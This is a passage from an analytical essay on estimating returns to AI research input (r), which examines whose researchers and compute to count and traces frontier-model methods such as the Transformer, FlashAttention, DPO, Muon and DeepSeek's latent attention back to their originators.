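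Those growth rates for staff and compute almost exactly match those Ho and Whitfill use. With their weights, the co-author's numbers give an r of 2.0, about twice their 0.96, and the whole difference comes from the output. The tenfold figure is uncertain. The co-author fitted a capability index to training compute and release date, and found progress of about 20-fold a year using all models, about 30-fold using only models that advanced the frontier of compute efficiency, and about 8-fold after also removing distilled models. Across that range, the same input would give an r between 1.8 and 3.0.

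OpenAI has hired many people for sales, marketing and product work since 2023, and the co-author suspects that research staff grew more slowly than total headcount. If so, using headcount lowers r, as a broader boundary does, and even the narrow r is too low. The co-author also considered using worldwide figures for researchers and research compute, but was less sure of them and saw no strong reason to expect OpenAI's software progress to differ from everyone else's in a particular direction.

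Even with an r of 2, progress might not accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. With these numbers, labour needs a weight of at least 0.47 for the adjusted value to exceed 1, but Ho and Whitfill give it only 0.33. Headcounts don't measure research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The co-author thinks much depends on this skill because better choices could produce more progress from the same amount of compute.

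Some modellers count no researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes software progress in its main model depend only on experiment compute, on the view that compute may be the main bottleneck, and adds human researchers in an appendix. The main model avoids the question of which people to count, but modellers still have to decide whose compute to include. It also rules out by assumption an intelligence explosion from software alone, because extra automated researchers would contribute nothing.

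### Separating the boundary from other differences

The table compares the estimates, which differ in several ways. Growth is per year, and r is given before any adjustment for fixed compute, except in the fourth row.

| Estimate | Counted as input | Period | Input growth | Software growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Authors of papers on vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4 |
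| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests of one chess program | 2013–2024 | 23% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Eth and Davidson, all algorithms | US programmers and computing graduates | 1970–2014 | About 7% | 28% | About 4 |
| Forethought, adjusted vision | The same vision authors | 2012–2022, projected forward | 1.9-fold | Adjusted | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Papers on language processing and deep learning | – | – | – | Above vision, below 3 |
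| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute at one laboratory | 2022–2025 | 3.2-fold | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | Discounted laboratory labour, and compute | Recent years | 2.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| AI Futures Model co-author | Staff or compute at OpenAI | From January 2023 | 2.3-fold to 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The next table tests the boundary more fairly by starting from the OpenAI estimate of 0.96 and changing one choice in each row. The two rows that change the boundary use the sector-wide growth rate of 23%. The assumption in the second of these rows that outsiders supply half of all research is only an illustration.

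| Change | Kind of difference | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff grow 23% a year, compute as before | Boundary, people only | 1.2 |
| Outsiders supply half of all input, which grows 23% a year | Boundary, people and compute | 1.6 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | Output | 2.0 |
| Staff and compute each double in a year | Period | 1.6 |
| Staff are the only input | Treatment of compute | 1.3 |
| Compute is the only input | Treatment of compute | 0.85 |
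| Compute counts only near-frontier experiments, whose number stays constant | Treatment of compute | 3.9 |

The row for the period uses Ho and Whitfill's rough figures for recent growth, in which AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year and OpenAI had more than doubled its stock of compute in the latest year. The row keeps software progress at threefold. If software progress has also changed since 2022, as the newer estimates suggest, the effects of the period and the output can't be told apart.

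The last row follows from Forethought's argument that a laboratory can't run many more of the most informative experiments than it could before, because these use nearly as much compute as a frontier model, and frontier models have grown about as fast as the supply of compute. On that view, most of the apparent growth in research input disappears, and r is far higher than in any of the table's boundary rows. Holding compute fixed brings r back to 1.3, the same as when staff are the only input.

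How much the boundary matters also depends on how the estimator treats compute. If staff are the only input, replacing OpenAI's growth rate with the sector's 23% raises r from 1.3 to 5.3. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and its growth rate doesn't change, the same replacement raises r only from 0.96 to 1.2.

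## Where the methods in frontier models came from

How much a broader boundary changes r depends on how much of the useful research outsiders do, which headcounts don't measure. A few developers have described their models in detail, and researchers have gathered some evidence by tracing the methods in those descriptions to whoever published them first. The outsiders' share depends on whether one counts the methods or weights them by the compute they save.

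### Counting methods

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counted how often the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 used each of 26 methods. The models included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, had introduced 14 of the methods, and the ten models adopted them 55 times in all. OpenAI had introduced 5, with 19 adoptions, and Meta 3, with 13.

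These figures can't show what academics contributed. The study compared companies, so its main list leaves out any method whose authors all worked at universities. Adam, a widely used rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, is missing for that reason. The study credits joint work between a company and a university to the company. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, is listed as Google's, although two of its three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both places.

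Cottier and colleagues credited each method to the earliest paper that introduced it, provided that the model papers or a survey of the field led back to that paper. This rule was often hard to apply. For pre-normalisation, which rescales the signal before each layer instead of after it, the survey credited two researchers at Meta, NVIDIA's engineers cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on computer vision. Cottier and colleagues chose the Meta paper because it was the earliest they found that used the method in a Transformer. They dropped weight decay, a standard way to stop a network fitting its data too closely, because its origin could go back as far as 1943. Dropping methods with such long histories probably removes more academic work than company work.

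*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) did include universities. It catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed the methods the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them, and credited each to its original paper. He also included work that had only inspired a modification, if the developers cited it.

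Barnett labels 7 of the methods academic and 29 industrial, and 6 of the industrial ones are from China. He doesn't name the institutions, but the original papers list their authors' employers. The table uses his sector label for methods that a company and a university developed together.

| Originator | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | 7 | The Transformer |
| OpenAI | 1 | Training a model to fill gaps in a text |
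| Meta | 6 | Spreading a model's weights over many chips |
| DeepSeek | 5 | A more compact memory for attention |
| Microsoft | 3 | Removing duplicate data from chips' memory |
| NVIDIA | 3 | Splitting single layers between chips |
| Other companies | 4 | Rotary encoding of word positions |
| Universities | 7 | AdamW, a refinement of Adam |

The outside share is 19% if only universities count as outside, and 78% if the frontier consists of Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta and DeepSeek account for just over half of the difference. Meta's place in the frontier is debatable, since Cottier and colleagues estimated that its largest training run had always been less than a sixth the size of the leader's.

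Both companies are probably overrepresented, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 methods listed for its model. Only five methods are listed for both models: the Transformer, rotary encoding, AdamW, a Microsoft technique for saving memory, and byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces. Two of those five came from universities and one from a frontier laboratory. This sample is tiny but less affected by self-citation.

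Barnett also estimated how much compute each method took, which helps show who could have developed it. Six of the seven academic methods took fewer than 10^21 operations in the original experiments. About half of all the methods would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. But among methods that needed substantial compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. Universities supplied 5 of the 22 methods dated before 2023 and 2 of the 14 dated 2023 or later. Those numbers are too small to establish a decline, though we would expect one as compute requirements rise. The methods also took more compute than estimated, because the estimates omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale.

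### Weighting methods by their gains

Counting methods gives the Transformer the same weight as a small change to one layer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides a way to weight them by estimating how much training compute each change saved. Its current version estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, or about 350-fold. The Chinchilla rebalancing, which corrected the balance between model size and data, adds a little under fourfold and brings the combined share of the two changes to 88%.

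An LSTM passes a running summary from one word to the next. Information from early in a text has to survive many steps, and training can't process all the words of a passage at once. The Transformer, which eight researchers published from Google in 2017, compares words with each other directly. In the study's experiments its error also fell faster as compute increased. After subtracting the error that no model can remove, the fitted curves for compute C are

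Transformer error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two errors equal gives the compute each design needs for the same performance. If the LSTM uses compute C, the ratio of its compute to the Transformer's grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports an extrapolated advantage of about 91-fold at 2017 compute levels. Much of the later growth, to about 350-fold, came from training the same design at larger scale, which depended more on money than on new ideas.

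The Chinchilla rebalancing changed how developers divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) times the number of words or word pieces it reads. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, developers would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow about equally, so each would be roughly 3.2 times as large. The two approaches perform about equally well near 10^20 operations and diverge above that.

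This gain came from correcting another frontier laboratory's mistake, and it wouldn't exist if developers had never followed the 2020 advice. Outsiders would have struggled to find the error, because a university could hardly have paid for DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. Barnett estimates that they took about 10^23 operations, some 2,600 times as many as the experiments in the original Transformer paper. The Transformer experiments ran on one machine with eight chips, which a university could have paid for.

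Two further gains would produce almost exactly the remaining 12%. The first is a doubling from mixture-of-experts, which Google brought to large language networks in 2017. This design uses only part of the network for each word. The second is a 1.33-fold gain from a group of smaller changes to the Transformer. Tested separately, pre-normalisation improved efficiency by 87%, rotary encoding by 44%, a new activation function from Google by 17%, and a simpler form of normalisation from academics by 9%. Multiplied together, these would give a 3.4-fold gain. Their combined effect was much smaller, either because the changes partly do the same job or because removing one part from a modern design disrupts the rest.

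If that 1.33-fold gain is divided in proportion to the separate results, everyone outside Google, DeepMind and OpenAI accounts for about 3% of the total gain, compared with 78% of Barnett's methods. Universities account for 19% of the methods and well under 1% of the gain.

Part of the drop reflects what the study measures. Of Barnett's 36 methods, 16 help developers use their chips better, for example by splitting a model across thousands of them. These save time or memory but not arithmetic operations, so they get almost no weight. Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that FlashAttention, an academic method for computing attention while moving less data, made some training runs three times as fast. The methods of Microsoft and NVIDIA, and several from universities, would count for much more in a measure of cost or speed.

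The outsiders' share of the gain also depends on the starting point. It is 3% when measured from the LSTM, since the Transformer outweighs everything else, but about 11% when measured from the early Transformer, because the Transformer's own contribution is then excluded. The 11% figure is more relevant to an estimate of r whose staff numbers begin in 2022 or 2023.

### How reliable the weights are

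The experiments used models of at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and the final set took three days on eight chips. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the study "heroically" extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of compute, so small errors in the slopes become large errors in the estimated gain. When the study varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the study had estimated the total gain at 6,930-fold. The Transformer's share varied less, from 63% to 78% across the same range, if the other gains stay unchanged.

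Two of the other weights are also shaky. The study calculated the Chinchilla gain from DeepMind's published formula without training any models to check it, and took the mixture-of-experts gain from earlier papers. Forethought cites later work that puts the mixture-of-experts gain at 7-fold or 20-fold, and growing with scale. Either figure would make the outsiders' share even smaller, as long as Google gets the credit for mixture-of-experts.

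Data could have the opposite effect. The study included no experiments on data, but Patel and Han ran some in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the 3,360-fold total by 12 to include data would make data nearly a quarter of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

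Most of the collections they tested are filtered selections from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, and outsiders assembled several of them. But an experiment on public data can't show how much laboratories gain from the data they buy or generate. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

None of these weights include post-training, and no study has traced and weighted post-training methods in the same way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI released the first of those models, so including post-training might raise the laboratories' share again.

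### The ancestry of the Transformer

All the weighted shares so far credit the Transformer entirely to Google. But much of its design came from elsewhere, including its best-known component, attention.

Early neural translation systems compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, at universities in Bremen and Montreal, introduced attention, which let the system refer back to the original sentence as it translated. Before writing each new word, the system scored every source word for relevance, turned the scores into weights that added up to one, and took the weighted average of the words' representations. It still used a recurrent network that, like the LSTM, processed words in sequence.

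The residual connections used in the Transformer came from image recognition. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research showed that adding layers to a network could make it worse, even on the images it had trained on. They fixed this by adding each block's input x to its output F(x), so that the block passes on x + F(x) and has to learn only a correction. This made networks with more than a hundred layers trainable. A few months earlier, researchers in Switzerland had published a similar shortcut with adjustable gates, an idea they took from the LSTM, which the Transformer later replaced.

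Google combined attention and residual connections in 2016, in a translation system that still used LSTMs. The decisive step came in 2017, when the Transformer replaced the recurrent network with attention between the words in each sentence. It kept residual connections around every block and also used layer normalisation, Adam and, for English to German, byte-pair encoding. Academics were wholly or partly responsible for the last three.

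### Three rules for assigning credit

Cottier and colleagues, like Barnett, credit a method to whoever first stated it, so the credit depends on how the method is defined. Google gets all the credit if the method is the complete Transformer, but two universities get it if the method is attention. Cottier and colleagues faced the same choice with pre-normalisation. They treated its use in a Transformer as a separate invention, which moved the credit from a vision paper at Microsoft to a language paper at Meta.

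Crediting whoever first makes a method work at scale avoids rewarding ideas that nobody has shown to work in large models. Under this rule, credit for the Transformer in language modelling might go to OpenAI for GPT-3, its very large model of 2020. But few organisations can afford to test ideas at that scale, so the rule partly rewards having the most compute. Applied strictly, it would give researchers elsewhere almost no credit, however good their ideas were.

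Dividing credit among a method and the earlier work it builds on is closer to how the Transformer came about, but someone has to choose the shares. Removing one component at a time can't determine them, because the credits can add up to more than 100%. If a deep Transformer fails without residual connections, they get credit for the entire gain, and attention may get the same credit when it is removed.

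The Shapley value, a method from game theory, offers a way around this by averaging what a component adds over every order in which one could assemble the parts. Suppose attention, residual connections and the removal of the recurrent network were all indispensable. Each would then add nothing unless it came last, which happens in a third of the orders, so each would get a third of the credit. The assumption is too strict, because Google's 2016 system worked well with only two of the three. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting earlier methods, and including layer normalisation, or the methods behind attention, would reduce Google's share further.

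The table applies these choices to the Transformer and leaves the credit for other methods unchanged.

| Basis | Universities | Other organisations | Google, DeepMind and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's 36 methods, counted equally | 19% | 58% | 22% |
| By gain, Transformer credited to Google or OpenAI | Under 1% | 3% | 97% |
| By gain, Transformer split three ways | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| By gain, Transformer credited to the inventors of attention | 72% | 3% | 25% |

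These differences are large enough to matter for r. An outside share of a little over 5% is enough to raise Ho and Whitfill's unadjusted estimate for OpenAI above 1. If shares of gain are a reasonable proxy for shares of research, the outside share is below that level when Google or OpenAI gets all the credit for the Transformer, and about ten times that level under the three-way split.

That substitution is loose, though. The shared credit is for work done in 2014 and 2015, so it is weak evidence of how useful academics have been since 2022. Microsoft's image researchers were also at the frontier of their own field in 2015, so someone who defines the frontier by the standards of the time might not count them as outsiders.

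### Methods that nobody can trace

Researchers can trace only the methods that developers disclose. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about them, and none of their ten models came from OpenAI. Barnett used open models for the same reason and warns that his list misses any methods that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic developed and kept secret. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index finds that frontier laboratories have since stopped reporting even the number of parameters in their models.

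Missing methods probably make the outside share look too large, since academics publish most of their work and laboratories don't. If the closed laboratories had 36 unpublished pretraining methods, the universities' share of the combined list would fall from 19% to 10%. Nobody knows the real number, or whether the unpublished methods save more compute than the published ones. Some of them may also have begun as ideas in public papers. Crediting those entirely to the laboratories would repeat the problem with the Transformer, but with no published record to correct it.

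## Academic and open-source researchers

The catalogues of innovations credit academics and open-source developers with the methods they invented. Outside researchers also help frontier laboratories by testing published ideas, building shared software and training people the laboratories later hire. Anyone building an input series has to treat these contributions separately, because the laboratories' headcount already reflects some of them.

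### FlashAttention

FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes the Transformer's attention step faster without changing the result. Attention compares every word in a passage with every other, producing an N × N table of scores for N words. A graphics chip has a large, slow memory and a tiny on-chip memory about ten times as fast. Standard software wrote the whole table to the slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never stores the whole table in the slow memory.

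Attention turns scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the total for its row. FlashAttention does this without needing the complete row at once. It keeps a running maximum and total, and rescales its partial results as each new block of scores arrives. It recalculates the scores when training needs them again. On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this raised the arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. A measure of software progress that counts operations would show a small loss, even though attention became almost six times as fast.

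The speedup for a whole model depends on the baseline. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as it did with standard implementations. BERT-large, a Google model that processes shorter passages, trained only 15% faster than the existing speed record, which was set with code that engineers had already heavily optimized.

Four of FlashAttention's five inventors were at Stanford and the fifth was at the University at Buffalo. Barnett's catalogue includes the method, and large companies still build on it. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 1.3 times those of NVIDIA's library on NVIDIA's B200 chips. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), two of them at Meta, started from that design and gained another 7.3% on average in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. There is only indirect evidence that the closed laboratories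 also build on FlashAttention.

The later versions also show how hard it is to sort researchers by employer. FlashAttention-4 has authors from two universities and four companies, including Meta and NVIDIA. Tri Dao, who was first author on the original paper, lists both Princeton and the company Together AI as affiliations.

### Direct preference optimisation

Developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual procedure was to train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), by six researchers at Stanford, showed that developers needed neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning.

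*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, R(x,y) for the reward and b for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is then

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

R(x,y) = b ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + b ln Z(x)

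Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But the standard model of preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference. Developers can therefore train the language model directly, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The method matched or beat existing ones in its inventors' tests with almost no tuning. They did not determine how well it generalises beyond its training data, or whether a slight fall in performance indicated over-optimisation. Neither result is a saving in training compute, so there is no obvious way to convert the method into a gain in software efficiency.

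Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO) in post-training Llama 3, but closed laboratories rarely describe their preference training, so it is hard to confirm whether they use it. DPO's main benefit is simplicity, which may matter more to small teams than to laboratories that already had a working reinforcement learning system. If so, DPO did more to reduce the compute that followers need to match the frontier (catch-up progress) than to advance the frontier itself.

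### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that converts errors on each batch of training text into changes to a model's weights. AdamW, the standard choice for years, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and six collaborators released as open-source code in 2024, treats each matrix of weights as a whole. It takes the proposed change, M, which has the decomposition

M = UΣVᵀ

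where Σ holds the strengths of the different directions in M. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength, so that a few dominant ones don't drown out the rest. Computing the decomposition exactly would be too slow. Muon instead rescales M and applies a cheap formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Muon's page on PyPI, the Python software index, lists its early results. Muon improved the speed record for training a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35, and trained a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 with $175 of compute.

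Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reports that Muon's advantage shrank as models and training data grew, and traces this to two flaws. Some weights kept growing until the chips' number format could no longer store them precisely. The size of Muon's changes to the weights also depended on the shape of the weight matrix. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a typical entry in the change was 1/√max(m,n), so large matrices changed too little and small ones too much. Moonshot fixed the first flaw with weight decay, which it took from AdamW, a method developed at a university. It fixed the second by multiplying each change by 0.2 × √max(m,n).

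After these corrections, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute in tests on models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot went on to train a 16-billion-parameter model with it on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The saving may be smaller at the frontier. The fitted curves for compute C were

Muon error = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW error = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

AdamW's error falls slightly faster as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio of Muon's compute requirement to AdamW's by about 9%. A frontier run in 2025 used roughly a million times the compute of the largest of these tests. At that scale, Muon would need 88% as much compute as AdamW. Because the published exponents are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 68% to above 100%.

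*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Muon as increasingly common in language-model training. The best-documented large user is still Moonshot, whose place at the frontier is debatable. Jordan later joined OpenAI, though that doesn't show OpenAI trains its models with Muon.

### The objection from scale

All three methods came to be used in large models, but they are outside ideas that succeeded, and they don't show how many others failed. Ho and Whitfill worried that nobody knows whether outside ideas work at frontier scale. If most of them fail, the laboratory that tests them at that scale arguably makes the decisive contribution.

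Optimisers provide good evidence for the objection. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 to 2 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025), a Stanford study, compares ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. With careful tuning, the speed-up from the best optimisers, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. That is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's result that Muon nearly halved the compute needed at similar sizes. Both teams searched for good AdamW settings, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation.

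A flaw can also do serious harm only in larger models. SOAP, an optimiser from Harvard, uses statistics about recent errors to adjust the changes it makes to a model, and its original code let those statistics go slightly out of date. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, found that this made training oscillate and then recover in a model with 621 million parameters, but diverge in one with 8 billion. With the statistics corrected, SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

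Finding and fixing such flaws takes a lot of compute. By a rough calculation, Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter model took several hundred times as much as the $175 demonstration. Muon still needed more engineering after that. In theory, it would add 0.5% to the arithmetic of a run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but *Dion* (2025) points out that Moonshot's code couldn't get near that figure because it repeated the same calculation on many chips. NVIDIA has since built Muon into its training software. In its test on the Kimi K2 design, the model's own calculations ran only about 2% slower than with AdamW.

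The objection largely does not apply to FlashAttention. It produces mathematically the same output as standard attention, so a laboratory has to check its speed on new chips but not whether a large model will still learn. Several other methods in Barnett's catalogue are also exact reformulations, which is partly why nine of the 36 methods took almost no training compute to develop.

Muon changes what a model learns, but it still transferred to a larger scale. Khona and colleagues used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token. The run took about 5 × 10^22 operations, more than a hundred times as many as the largest of Moonshot's comparison runs. The Muon model averaged 63.5 on coding tests, compared with 59.0 for AdamW, but did worse on mathematics, averaging 80.8 compared with 84.0. This is encouraging evidence, though a frontier run is about ten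 thousand times larger than this one.

Laboratories' own ideas fail too. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared optimisers on a 720-million-parameter model and found that Lion, which came from Google, was among those that scaled poorly. To judge outside ideas fairly, one would have to compare their failure rate with that of laboratories' own ideas, but laboratories publish too few of their failures for anyone to do this.

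The objection is an argument for a low spillover weight. As an invented example, suppose outsiders spend ten person-years inventing a method and a laboratory spends ten more making it work at scale. If the laboratory would have needed fifteen to do everything itself, the outsiders saved it five, and each of their person-years has a weight of 0.5. If only one such project in ten succeeds, the average weight falls to 0.05, or lower if the laboratory spends time testing the other nine. The weight would be zero only if the laboratory gained nothing from the successes, which the history of Muon makes hard to believe, at least for Moonshot.

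### Testing ideas and building tools

Academics can reduce that waste by testing ideas before a laboratory does. The Stanford comparison gave developers a reason to ignore most of the claimed speed-ups. Weights & Biases' *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a summary of the same study, explains that the claims were inflated partly because researchers often reused one optimiser's settings for another, although the best settings can differ greatly. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that SOAP beat AdamW in runs of ordinary length but lost to it in longer ones. Such results save a laboratory effort when they lead it to avoid a bad method, but a catalogue of the methods used in finished models would not show that contribution.

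Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Khona and colleagues found that Muon kept working when each training step used up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW got worse. Muon therefore lets a developer spread a run over more chips, an advantage that few universities could have discovered. A laboratory that had seen only the 1.1-fold speed-up found at Stanford might reasonably have dropped Muon.

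Shared tools make ideas easier to try. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, now includes the Muon optimiser and lets users choose between Jordan's original scaling and Moonshot's correction. But PyTorch came from Meta, and its rival TensorFlow from Google, so "open-source developers" and "company researchers" overlap. Popular code can also mislead researchers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that the standard settings in such code substantially affected which optimiser performed best.

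A tool's value to frontier AI depends little on how many people maintain it. FlashAttention had five authors, and any laboratory with suitable chips could use the code. A headcount would give those five the same weight as five people who wrote a library that nobody used.

### The size and resources of academia

Academia has lost ground to industry for two decades. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift in *Science* in 2023, and Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises their figures. About 70% of people with doctorates in AI went into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built the largest model of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. In 2021, US government agencies other than the Department of Defense gave academics $1.5 billion for AI research. Google spent the same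 amount on DeepMind alone in 2019.

More recent counts of models show the same pattern. Stanford's AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's data, put industry's share of notable models at nearly 90% in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. The remainder isn't all academic because it includes collaborations, which Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) defines as models for which universities and companies each supply at least 30% of the authors. Counts of finished models also miss researchers who improved other people's models, such as the inventors of FlashAttention.

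For r, growth rates matter more than shares. The yearly rates below assume that the 2023 figures run to about 2022.

| Measure | Change | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI research faculty | Roughly flat since 2006 | About 0% |
| Industry hiring of AI researchers | Eightfold since 2006 | About 14% |
| Share of AI doctorates entering industry | 20% to 70% in two decades | About 6% |
| Hardware used to develop the methods in Barnett's catalogue | – | 2.1-fold |
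| Computing performance per dollar | – | 1.3-fold |

If academic research makes up a tenth of usable research and isn't growing, including it means that total input grows at nine-tenths of the laboratories' log rate. This raises Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI from 0.96 to about 1.06. Zero growth is probably too low, though, because a count of faculty omits the students and postdoctoral researchers who do much of the work in universities, and academic compute has surely grown since 2006.

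Nobody has a yearly series for that compute, but Barnett's trends suggest that universities will find it hard to keep up. The hardware used to develop new methods has grown 2.1-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar has grown only 1.3-fold, so a university would have to raise its hardware budget by about 65% every year to keep pace. FlashAttention needed the equivalent of two or three H100 chips. If the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will need about a thousand. Some useful ideas will still need little hardware, but past academic successes may overstate what academics can contribute now.

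### Papers, students and supervisors

Most AI papers are poor candidates for the input series because they describe work that isn't meant to reduce the compute needed to train frontier models. A paper that applies an existing network to medical scans may be excellent research but contribute nothing to software efficiency. Even work with the right aim often changes nothing, as with the many optimisers claimed to beat AdamW.

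Paper counts also miss important work. Jordan and his collaborators announced Muon in a blog post with code, so a database of scholarly papers could include dozens of failed optimisers but omit the original description of one that succeeded. Many papers also have authors at companies, so adding paper counts to laboratory headcounts would count some people twice. Identifying the people behind methods that developers adopted avoids these problems, but it leaves out failed attempts, which are part of the effort of finding successful methods.

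Training needs different treatment. Suppose a professor spends a fifth of her time for five years training a doctoral student, who then works at a frontier laboratory for ten years. The series already includes the student's ten person-years, and the training is part of what makes that work useful. Adding the professor's one person-year would count the same contribution twice. National accountants leave flour out of output for a similar reason when they have already counted the bread.

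The series can still include the professor's own research and the student's research before graduation, because both are separate from the later laboratory work. Only the teaching should be left out. Including its person-years would slow the measured growth of input and push r up, because faculty numbers have been flat while laboratory staff have grown quickly.

Teaching matters even though the series leaves it out. Laboratories could hardly have grown as they did without universities, and part of that growth came from hiring a larger share of each year's graduates. Industry already hires 70% of new doctorates, so that share can rise by at most another 43%, while AI companies have recently almost doubled their staff each year. They can still recruit from other companies and other fields, but those recruits may know less about frontier research.

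## Chinese laboratories and companies outside the frontier

Researchers at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba do much the same job as researchers at OpenAI, so the objection that most academic papers have other aims hardly applies to them. They belong in the input series if their work improves the software that frontier laboratories use. If they only rediscover what those laboratories already know, counting them raises measured input even though their work doesn't add to frontier progress. Most of the Chinese laboratories probably do some of both.

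### An invention from DeepSeek

The "more compact memory for attention" in Barnett's catalogue is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024. It reduces the memory a model needs while generating text.

When a model chooses each new word, attention compares a list of numbers for the current word (its query) with another list for every earlier word (its key). It then averages a third set of lists, the values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query. Models store the keys and values of earlier words to avoid recalculating them. V2 makes 128 such comparisons in parallel in each layer, and each key and value has 128 numbers. Standard attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per word in every layer.

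DeepSeek's method stores a summary instead. Each layer starts with 5,120 numbers describing a word, h, and a trained matrix D compresses them to 512:

c = Dh

For each of the 128 comparisons, two more matrices, K and V, can rebuild the key and the value from c:

key = Kc, value = Vc

The model doesn't actually have to rebuild the keys, because it can rearrange the comparison with the query q:

qᵀ(Kc) = (Kᵀq)ᵀc

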